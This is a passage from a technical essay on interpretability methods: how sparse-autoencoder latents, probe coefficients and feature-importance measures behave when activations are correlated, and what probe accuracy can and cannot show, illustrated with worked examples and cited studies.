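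The researchers argue that different SAEs often describe the same region of activation space with different axes. To show how this could happen, they simulated data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so each SAE can divide it differently.

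If this explanation is right, two probes on two SAEs could make nearly the same predictions yet share no latents within such a region. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, far more than a single plane. According to the paper, the simulation shows one possible cause but does not prove that it explains every unstable latent.

Predictive accuracy can also stay similar while the latents change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet probes that used a single latent had broadly similar accuracy at every amount of data, so a probe's accuracy can't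 confirm that its latents are reproducible. The comparison varied the training data instead of the random starting point, so it doesn't measure how much two full-size SAEs would differ.

### An elastic-net probe with 82 latents

A worked example posted online uses both a penalty and sparse features to look for the SAE latents that Gemma 2 2B uses for artificial intelligence and computers. The data were 64 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about computing and one about a human or traditional counterpart. From about 16,000 latents, the author kept the 2,000 that individually best distinguished the two groups, then fitted an elastic-net probe. Cross-validation selected a pure L1 penalty, which left 82 latents with non-zero weights. The probe classified all the training sentences and 88.5% of the validation sentences correctly.

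The reported scores are consistent with 23 correct answers out of 26 validation sentences, which would leave about 102 sentences for training. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would then be roughly 70% to 98%. The list of latents is also less selective than it looks, because the lasso can keep at most as many features as there are training examples, as Zou and Hastie point out. That limit would be about 102 here, however many latents the SAE had.

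The 82 weights show that a short, readable formula can distinguish these two groups of sentences fairly well. They also give the analyst leads to investigate. For example, a latent described as relating to fortune cookies and superstitions has the eighth-largest weight, which is negative, and the analyst can check which sentences activated it.

The ranking is much weaker evidence about how Gemma represents AI. The latent with the largest weight relates to innovation and technology. The latent described as referring to artificial intelligence comes twelfth, with about a quarter of that weight. The model may rely less on the AI latent for these sentences. But the technology latents may also be correlated with it and have received most of the weight under the L1 penalty, or the latents may have different scales. A latent could also track computing well and still get a weight of zero because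 it adds little to the latents already in the probe.

The author also combined the 82 latents' directions, each multiplied by its weight, into a single steering vector. Steering strongly against it made Gemma describe itself as a woman of the sea and the moon, in increasingly repetitive text. This tests the combined direction rather than any individual weight, and the author reported no comparison with a random vector of the same length. Refitting the probe on resampled pairs of sentences would show how often each latent keeps its place in the list. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained from a different starting point would show whether the list depends on the particular SAE.

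## Which importance measures still mean something when features are correlated?

An analyst can measure how much worse the predictions get when a feature is removed, instead of reading its coefficient. The several ways of removing a feature mostly give the same rankings if the features are uncorrelated, but they can give opposite rankings if the features are correlated.

### Three features, two of them identical

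Suppose a least-squares regression has three features. x₁ and x₂ are identical and jointly explain 40% of the target's variance. x₃ is independent of them and explains another 20%. An analyst could measure:

- single-feature performance: how much a regression on that feature alone explains;
- drop-and-refit importance: how much a new regression without the feature loses;
- the Shapley share: how much the feature adds when it enters the regression, averaged over every order in which the features could enter;
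- permutation importance: how much the error rises when the analyst keeps the fitted regression and shuffles the feature's values among the inputs;
- conditional permutation importance: the same rise when the analyst shuffles values only among inputs on which the other features agree.

Group importance applies any of these measures to several features at once. All figures in the table are percentages of the target's variance. The permutation rows give half the rise in squared error, because shuffling a feature removes its signal and adds an equal amount of noise.

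| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature performance | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Drop and refit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Shapley share | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Permutation, weights (1, 1) on x₁ and x₂ | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Permutation, weights (2, 0) on x₁ and x₂ | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Depending on the row, x₁ is twice as important as x₃, equally important, half as important or not important at all. The measures agree about x₃ and about x₁ and x₂ as a pair, but not about x₁ or x₂ alone. For a logistic probe, the analyst would use log loss or AUC instead of variance, and the figures would not add up so neatly, but the same disagreements would appear.

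### Dropping a feature

In a linear model, the drop-and-refit loss has a simple form, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give as

loss from dropping feature j = βⱼ² × (variance of feature j that the other features cannot predict)

For two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 and true coefficients of (1, 1), dropping either one raises the squared error by 0.02, but dropping both raises it by 3.98. Adding up the two individual increases therefore misses 99% of what the pair contributes.

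An importance score near zero is still correct for someone deciding which features to leave out. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) call this task selection and distinguish it from attribution, which describes how predictive information is spread over the features. Drop-and-refit and conditional permutation are not designed for attribution. Du, Roeder and Wasserman prove that, under squared error, both methods estimate what a feature adds to all the others.

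Drop-and-refit can also identify features that are only correlated with the relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated a target equal to x₁ + x₂ plus noise, with three irrelevant features. The two relevant features had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the irrelevant features got the highest importance scores. Single-feature performance would also rank them highest. Each irrelevant feature alone explains 64% of the variance, because it is correlated with both relevant features, while each relevant feature alone explains 56%. Dropping an irrelevant feature and refitting does not reduce the explained variance. Dropping a relevant one reduces it by 1.1 percentage points, which is small but easy to detect with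 the study's 1,000 inputs.

Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will take a loss of zero to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature. They recommend dividing the loss by the feature's unshared variance, which in a linear model gives exactly βⱼ². They consider a linear model's coefficient a clear measure of importance, though they accept that this is debatable. For a probe, the correction brings back the original difficulty, because the squared coefficient is just as imprecise as the coefficient and is also large for a suppressor.

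### Sharing the credit

Shapley shares are much steadier than coefficients. In an earlier example, two features had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and a small change in one feature's correlation with the target transformed the coefficients. The shares hardly move:

| | Correlations with target 0.50 and 0.50 | Correlations with target 0.50 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.25 and −0.75 |
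| Drop-and-refit loss | 0.1% and 0.1% | 3.1% and 1.1% |
| Shapley shares | 12.6% and 12.6% | 14.0% and 12.1% |

But the shares depend on how many near-copies the analyst includes. If the regression had ten copies of x₁ instead of two, each would get 4%, and x₃ would look five times as important as any of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman also point out that a feature can get a large share even when the outcome does not depend on it, because it duplicates features that matter.

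Exact Shapley shares for d features require 2ᵈ fits, one for every subset. Analysts sample subsets instead, but Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the sample must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which can mean thousands of refits. They conclude that Shapley values offer little beyond drop-and-refit. That seems too harsh if the aim is attribution, because a drop-and-refit loss of zero for each of two informative neurons doesn't show where the information is.

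Du and colleagues propose a way to attribute importance without the refits. They transform the correlated features into independent ones, measure the importance of those, and assign it back to the original features. For normally distributed features and a linear model, the result is a classical division of the explained variance, which gives 20, 20 and 20 in the three-feature example. The scores depend on the transformation the analyst chooses.

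The Shapley shares of 20 for each feature don't show that x₁ and x₂ explain the same variance. Commonality analysis shows this overlap by dividing the explained variance into the part unique to each feature and the part common to each combination of features. In the example, 40% is common to x₁ and x₂, 20% is unique to x₃, and every other part is zero.

A negative common part indicates suppression. In the earlier suppressor example, the target is s, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If s and d have the same variance, x₁ alone explains 50% of the variance in s, x₂ alone explains none, and both together explain 100%. The unique parts are therefore 100% for x₁ and 50% for x₂, and the common part is −50%. The Shapley shares are 75% and 25%, so an analyst who saw only those would think that x₂ carried some of the signal. The drawback of commonality analysis is that n features produce 2ⁿ − 1 parts, which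 is 1,023 for ten features and about 10¹⁵ for fifty neurons.

### Permuting features creates inputs that never occur

According to *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, shuffling a feature's values is supposed to mimic the feature's absence from the model. It does this imperfectly because the other features cannot take over. Dropping x₁ and refitting lets x₂ take over its weight, but shuffling x₁ with the weights fixed at (2, 0) leaves x₂ with a weight of zero, so the predictions become much less accurate.

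Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that for a least-squares fit the expected rise in mean squared error is

2βⱼ² × (variance of feature j)

In a linear regression, a feature's permutation importance is twice the square of its standardised coefficient, so permuting the features adds no information beyond the coefficients. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give the same predictions, but the permutation importance of x₁ is 10 with the first weights and 40 with the second.

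For non-linear models, permutation also has the problem that most of the score comes from inputs unlike the model's training data. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, shuffling one of them raises the standard deviation of the gap between them from 0.14 to 1.41. The gap then exceeds three times its original standard deviation in about three-quarters of the shuffled inputs, compared with 0.3% of real inputs. Hooker and Mentch compare this to testing the importance of pregnancy in a medical model by asking for predictions about pregnant men.

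They demonstrated the effect in a simulation with ten features whose true coefficients they knew. x₁ to x₅ all had a coefficient of 1, and x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation scores for random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 inputs ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. A forest has to extrapolate in regions without data, and its predictions there mix the effects of the two features. Neural networks gave erratic predictions in those regions. The scores for linear models ranked all the features correctly, but the coefficients of those models were precise because the simulation had very little noise. A linear probe with poorly determined coefficients would have equally poorly determined permutation scores.

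*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that whether the higher scores count as bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, a cluster of correlated markers with raised scores may help locate the variant that matters. Permutation also gives evidence about what a probe would do on new text in which the correlation no longer held. But it changes only the probe's inputs, so unlike ablation, it cannot show what the network would do.

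### Restricting the permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible inputs by shuffling a feature only among inputs that agree on the other features. Few inputs agree on all of them, so analysts usually predict the feature from the others, shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use a threshold to adjust how strict the conditioning is in random forests, which makes the measure more like drop-and-refit or more like ordinary permutation. Analysts who report conditional scores should therefore report that setting too.

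Shuffled residuals can still fall outside the range of the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, avoid this with three changes to the procedure:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by replacing every value with the normal value of the same rank.
2. Predict each converted feature from the others, shuffle the residuals and add them back.
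3. Convert the results back to the original scale, so that no value lies outside the feature's observed range.

They prove that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

One test of the method used Hooker and Mentch's ten features. When x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the true importance of each is 0.167. At a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance falls to 0.033, slightly below that of a feature with half the coefficient. For linear models and neural networks, the estimates averaged over 50 simulations nearly matched the true values. The estimates for random forests varied more. Ordinary permutation still gave x₁ and x₂ about the same scores as in the uncorrelated case for linear models and neural networks, and higher scores for random forests.

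They also fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices. Under ordinary permutation, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220, or 2.6 times the variance of the prices. With the restricted permutation, its score fell to 0.72, and road access and property tax became the most important features. A related method from the same paper uses synthetic copies of the features, called knockoffs, and gave the zoning feature a score of 54. In theory the restricted permutation and knockoff methods estimate the same quantity, so the 75-fold difference suggests that real data can badly violate their shared assumption. Because the true importances are unknown, the result is evidence that ordinary permutation exaggerated the zoning feature's importance, but not that 0.72 is correct.

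The method would need adapting for SAE latents. A latent that is zero on 99% of inputs has the same rank on all of those inputs, so the ranks cannot produce a normal distribution.

### The range over all good models

When many sets of coefficients predict almost equally well, an analyst can report how much a feature's importance varies among them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this range model class reliance. For a single model f, they define its reliance on a feature as a ratio:

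MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (expected loss with the original data)

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The analyst then chooses a tolerance ε and a reference model, usually one that predicts well, and considers every model of a given type whose loss is at most ε above the reference model's. These models form the Rashomon set. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

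Suppose the target is the sum of two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, plus noise with a variance of 1. The best linear model has a loss of 1, and we accept any linear model with a loss of up to 1.02.

| Feature shuffled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Either neuron alone | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Both neurons together | 8.3 | 9.4 |

Some good models ignore neuron 1 completely and others depend on it heavily, but all of them depend heavily on the pair. The interval of a feature's importance across good models is more informative than any single ranking, because its width shows how precisely the data determine that importance. If the upper end is low, an analyst could discard the feature with little loss of accuracy, and if the lower end is high, every good model of this type needs it.

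The interval depends on the tolerance and the type of model, both of which the analyst chooses. Computing it also involves the same impossible inputs as ordinary permutation. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version, which generally gives intervals closer to 1. In their simulations, bootstrap confidence intervals for the range were about two to four times as wide as standard ones for a single model. The wider intervals covered the true reliance under moderate non-linearity, where the standard ones began to fail, but both kinds failed when the non-linearity was strong.

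Computing the range is easy for linear models with squared error, but it can be intractable for the log loss, especially at the upper end. A practical substitute is to collect many good models and compute the range among them, although this range may be too narrow. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects such models for logistic regressions with ten non-zero coefficients chosen from 1,000 features, using simulated data with a correlation parameter of 0.9. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 in the best model found, but the two had similar importance across 1,000 good models, so the paper concludes that they are nearly interchangeable.

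Fisher and colleagues also applied their method to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Its formula is proprietary, so they fitted models that predicted the score from criminal records, age, race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. To draw this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one of the good models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does. A behaviour regression would need the same assumption about the network, which good predictions alone can't confirm.

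### Grouping features and resampling the data

The measures in the first table agree about the pair, so one remedy is to cluster correlated features and measure each cluster's importance. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) tested this with a target that depended on only one of two features. As the correlation between them rose to 1, the irrelevant feature's importance grew from almost zero to half the total, but the pair's importance stayed constant.

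A group score can't show which features in the group matter or whether any are irrelevant. Larger groups also tend to score higher because they contain more features. Clustering by pairwise correlation can miss dependence that involves many features, such as a feature that is the sum of ten others. Checking how well the other groups predict each feature would reveal such dependence.

Resampling shows whether a feature ranking would stay similar in a new sample. The analyst refits the regression on a few hundred bootstrap samples and records how often each feature ranks in, say, the top ten. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) combined resampling with sets of good models. For each of 20 bootstrap samples per dataset, it compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees. It measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1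 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On two datasets, the best tree's ranking was a poor guide to the larger set's ranking. Using the best 100 trees instead raised τ from −0.22 to 0.64 on a banking dataset and from 0.02 to 0.59 on the other.

Bootstrap estimates vary around the original sample's estimate, not around the true value. For instance, if two neurons have equal true coefficients but estimates of 1.6 and 0.4, and the difference has a standard error of 1.15, the first neuron will rank higher in about 85% of bootstrap samples. Activations from the same prompt resemble one another, so resampling individual tokens instead of whole prompts makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Resampling also cannot detect suppressors, because their large coefficients can be stable across samples.

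## What does accurate prediction establish by itself?

A regression's accuracy is evidence about its features as a set, even when we cannot tell which of them matter. If a probe predicts a label well on held-out inputs, the features together contain information about the label that this kind of classifier can extract. This does not show that the network uses that information.

Collinearity barely weakens the claim, because it concerns the predictions and not how the regression divides the weight. Suppose the logistic formula is correct, the fit has no penalty, and the number of training inputs n is much larger than the number of coefficients d. On new data from the same source, the expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

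d / (2n)

This formula does not include the correlations among the features. Collinearity makes the estimates vary most in the directions where changing the coefficients has the least effect on the loss, and the two effects cancel. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 and 1,000 inputs, the fit has three coefficients, counting the intercept, so the uncertainty in them adds only 0.0015 to an average loss of 0.463. If the two neurons were uncorrelated in a new kind of text, the same uncertainty would add about 0.06.

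### Keeping related examples together

A held-out score is misleading if the test set contains near-copies of training examples. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects an error of this kind in the paper's first version, which reported 84.5% accuracy for a probe that had to pick which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. Each pair of replies had produced two rows of data, the difference between the two activation vectors and the same difference with its sign reversed. A random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set, and a probe without an intercept that gets the first row right automatically gets the second right. When Kirin kept pairs together and stopped cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the replies differ, accuracy was 61.5%.

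Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. Another of Kirin's probes labelled single replies as preferred or rejected. Most test replies had a partner in the training set from the same conversation with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give them the partner's label. It scored 21.75%, which the first version presented as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison. The corrected figure is 54.9%. Yen (2026) describes the same problem in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, for a probe that detects conflicts between a text and a model's memory. That probe's accuracy was 24% with a random split and 56% when both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split.

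The check doesn't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models. But in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), duplicate activations produced AUCs near 1.0 even in a control designed to contain nothing worth detecting. The layer and penalty must also be chosen without the test data, because the layer with the best test score out of thirty will look better than it is.

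### How much does the text alone predict?

A probe's accuracy may come from an obvious property of the input. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests a probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After the researchers linearly removed length from every activation coordinate, the AUC was still 0.842, so length explains little of the probe's success.

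*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies stronger baselines to well-known probes. For text, the baseline is a classifier or regression on short sequences of characters or words. For Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, the baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores later flips that change a disc's colour.

| What the probe predicts | Baseline | Published probes |
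|---|---|---|
| Locations in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

Garg recommends reporting the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves:

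(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the baseline's score, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. With a ceiling of 1, the truth probes cover (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the two, which is good evidence that they detect more than wording. The user-attribute probes have almost no room to improve on the baseline, because the conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attributes. Their accuracy therefore can't establish or rule out that the model represents its user.

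A test set can also understate a probe's advantage over its baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On the main test set, they scored 94.0%, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that only counted words. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%, but the gap between them grew from 10.7 to 21.9 percentage points.

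### Control tasks

A flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn a task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a second, meaningless task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use that tag wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Each word has to keep the same tag because, if every occurrence got a fresh random tag, all probes would score at chance on held-out text.

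They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their probes read ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

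The neural network scored 0.1 points higher, but it was also much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Probes on layer 2 are slightly less accurate than probes on layer 1, and barely more accurate than probes on a layer with random weights, but they are the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on recognising individual words.

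Selectivity assumes that the activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method uses the pretrained model as part of the probe, and it reached 74% on the control task even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was learning little of the task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so a probe that memorises labels requires many bits even if it is accurate.

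The right control depends on what else a probe could use to predict well. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, activations copied from early in the chain of thought led to a correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting an activation's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

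Yen used random directions as a control for a probe trained on one dataset and applied to another. At the last layer, the probe distinguished 108 claims that a model had silently corrected from 62 that it had copied, with an AUC of 0.98. But 95% of random directions at that layer had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so an AUC of 0.85 would have meant very little. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and even that result depended on how Yen drew them.

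### Does one set of features add to another?

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether layer 12 contains anything about the label that a probe can't get from layer 6. Fitting a separate probe to each layer and subtracting the scores doesn't answer this. If layer 6 identifies the usual part of speech for each word, and layer 12 identifies only the exceptions, layer 12 will score worse despite containing something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare nested sets instead:

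gain = performance(baseline and new features) − performance(baseline alone)

One test of the nested comparison used ELMo, with word vectors that ignore context as the baseline. When separate probes predicted coarse part-of-speech tags from each layer, log loss was 0.04 bits per word higher for layer 2 than for layer 1. The nested comparison reduced this gap to 0.02 bits, because much of the information layer 2 seemed to have lost was already in the word vectors.

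The analyst should report a confidence interval for the gain, and should test both probes on the same held-out inputs so that their losses can be subtracted input by input. Suppose adding layer 12 lowers the average loss on 2,000 prompts from 0.412 to 0.391, a gain of 0.021. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, their mean has a standard error of 0.20/√2,000, or 0.0045, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.012 to 0.030. If the losses themselves have a standard deviation of 0.5, treating the two averages as independent would give an interval of −0.010 to 0.052, which includes zero, and the analyst would miss a clear improvement. When several prompts come from the same source text, the analyst should compute the interval by resampling whole source texts. The interval accounts only for the choice of test inputs, so it is also useful to refit both probes on resampled training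 data.

Comparing held-out loss with and without a set of features supports a statement such as "adding the layer 12 features lowers held-out log loss by 0.021", but it doesn't identify which of those features are responsible. A gain of zero is harder to interpret. By the d/(2n) rule, fitting 200 extra coefficients to 10,000 inputs raises expected loss by about 0.01, enough to cancel a real gain of the same size. Two layers that contain the same information will also each add nothing when the other is already included.

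### A failed probe is weak evidence of absence

When a linear probe does no better than guessing, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't use. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier could not extract it.

Othello-GPT is a less extreme case. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever s × t is +1. If all four combinations are equally common, neither s nor t is correlated with the disc's colour, so a logistic regression on both gives them coefficients of zero. A regression predicting "mine" or "theirs" needs only s. This is why a linear probe on the same kind of network can reach 99% accuracy with "mine" and "theirs" as labels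 but 74% with "black" and "white".

When a linear probe does poorly, a non-linear probe is a sensible second test. Kirin's small neural network picked the preferred reply 3.3 percentage points more often than the linear probe, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.4. But in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a neural network generally did no better where a linear probe had done poorly, which makes those failures more informative. The information could still be at another layer or token position, or the probe might need more training examples to find it. A negative result is most useful when the analyst states the probe type, layer, token position and number of training examples, and reports the upper end of the score's interval.

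### When two properties occur together

A probe can pass every check described so far and still predict the wrong property. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026) describes a classifier intended to identify people's professions from biographies. Its output matched their profession 63% of the time and their gender 87%. If gender and profession always occur together in a dataset, they also occur together in a random held-out portion, so testing on that portion can't show which one the classifier predicts.

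In experiments posted online, researchers tested which of two properties a probe follows when both distinguish its training examples. They trained probes on activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish passages that differed in two ways, such as Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. After doing this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, they found that they could assign each property a single number, its feature strength, such that the difference between two strengths predicts how far the probe's log-odds favour one property over the other. For pairs not used to estimate the strengths, this difference correctly predicted which property the probe favoured 96.5% of the time.

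The mean activations explain most of the ranking. Let a be the average change in activations from English to Spanish, and b the change from prose to code. If the two changes simply add, the difference in means between the training classes is a + b. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint, so a probe that uses the difference in means as its weights gives it a score of

(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

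If a has length 3 and b has length 2, Spanish prose scores 2.5, so the probe groups it with Spanish code. English code scores −2.5. The probe follows language in both cases, although whether the text was code predicted the training labels equally well. For a logistic probe, the relevant lengths are those measured relative to the noise within each class.

Language and leetspeak (writing with digits in place of some letters) were among the strongest properties. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a probe for lying could easily end up detecting some difference in style between the honest and dishonest examples instead. Adding examples in which the two properties disagreed helped, while making the lies more blatant hardly did. The number of these added examples mattered more than their share of the data. The probe rankings were nearly identical in four other models.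 However, a language model wrote most of the passages, AI agents ran much of the work without a detailed code review, and the author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

### Probes on new kinds of text

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. They tested the probes on data increasingly unlike the training data and scored how well each one ordered answers by quality, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The table gives the results for a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

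| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. The probe beat this only when it was trained and tested on data from the same dataset. New linear probes trained on each dataset still performed well, so the information was still present, but its relationship to the activations had changed.

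A probe's predictions can suffer less when one aspect of the prompts changes than when a move to another dataset changes many. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe for errors in tracking which facts belong to which entity. Without retraining, the probe kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136) when tests separately introduced new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference.

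A probe can also rank examples well even when its decision threshold fails. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept similar AUCs when applied to later versions of the same models. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

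A probe can score lower on new data because the data are less informative, even if the network represents them just as well. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, then made the studies noisier. A probe's R² for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² that the input allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe achieved 78% of the possible improvement over the baseline before the change and 82% after it, so the network still represented about the same proportion of the information in the data.

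## Does the network use the features that the regression uses?

Recorded activations can't show what would happen if somebody changed a feature inside the network, because nobody intervened while the network produced them. An accurate probe may therefore rely on information that later layers ignore, or on a different feature from the one the network uses.

### Information that the network doesn't need

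Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a chosen property could not matter. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they made tense useless for the task by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training pairs. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, using the vectors that the network produced for them.

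The probe was 78% to 83% accurate across four network designs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was about as accurate, at 80% to 83%, for networks trained on equally large samples with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 75–84% to 60–63%.

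The filtering was imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the benchmark's labels for only 89% of sentences. But Ravichander and colleagues also added properties to artificial data as noise, and probes still recovered them well above chance. Training rewards a network for correct answers and usually doesn't penalize it for leaving an irrelevant property in its activations.

### A classifier can choose a different feature

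In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) generated 10,000 points with four variables. Both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1 in one class and below 1 in the other. Apart from a little noise, either product alone was enough to classify every point.

Wetzel trained a neural network on these points and separately ran a symbolic classifier, a program that searches for a short formula to separate the classes. The symbolic classifier returned x₁x₂. To find out what the network computed, Wetzel searched for a formula that increased in the same direction as the network's score at each point, and found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's score was strongly correlated with this sum and only weakly correlated with either product.

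The difference would matter for an input with products of 0.5 and 3, which the dataset excluded. The symbolic classifier would put this input in the low class, but the network would put it in the high class if its cut-off for the sum were about 2.

Fitting the symbolic classifier to the network's decisions instead of the true labels would not have solved this problem, because a network that makes no mistakes produces decisions identical to the labels. The network's continuous score contains more information than its decisions, so it is a better target for a behaviour regression.

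### How far does a behaviour regression help?

The features in a behaviour regression could affect the output, but something earlier in the network may instead have caused both.

Suppose an early attention head detects harmful requests and writes a signal with a variance of 1 into two neurons. Neuron B equals the signal, and the model's log-odds of refusing are 2B. Neuron A equals the signal plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25, and no later layer uses it. A least-squares regression of the log-odds on A alone gives a coefficient of 1.6 and explains 80% of the variance, even though changing A would not affect whether the model refuses.

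Adding B to the regression gives the correct coefficients, 0 for A and 2 for B. But an analyst may have only an approximate measure of B, such as an SAE latent. If the latent also has independent error with a variance of 0.25, A and the latent each get a coefficient of 0.89.

Adding features to the regression can also hide one that the network uses. If an early neuron affects the output only through a later neuron, a regression on both gives the early neuron a coefficient of zero.

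An analyst could avoid omitting causes by recording everything a layer outputs at every token position, since the rest of the network receives no other input. But collinearity would still leave many individual coefficients poorly determined.

### Weights that need no fitting

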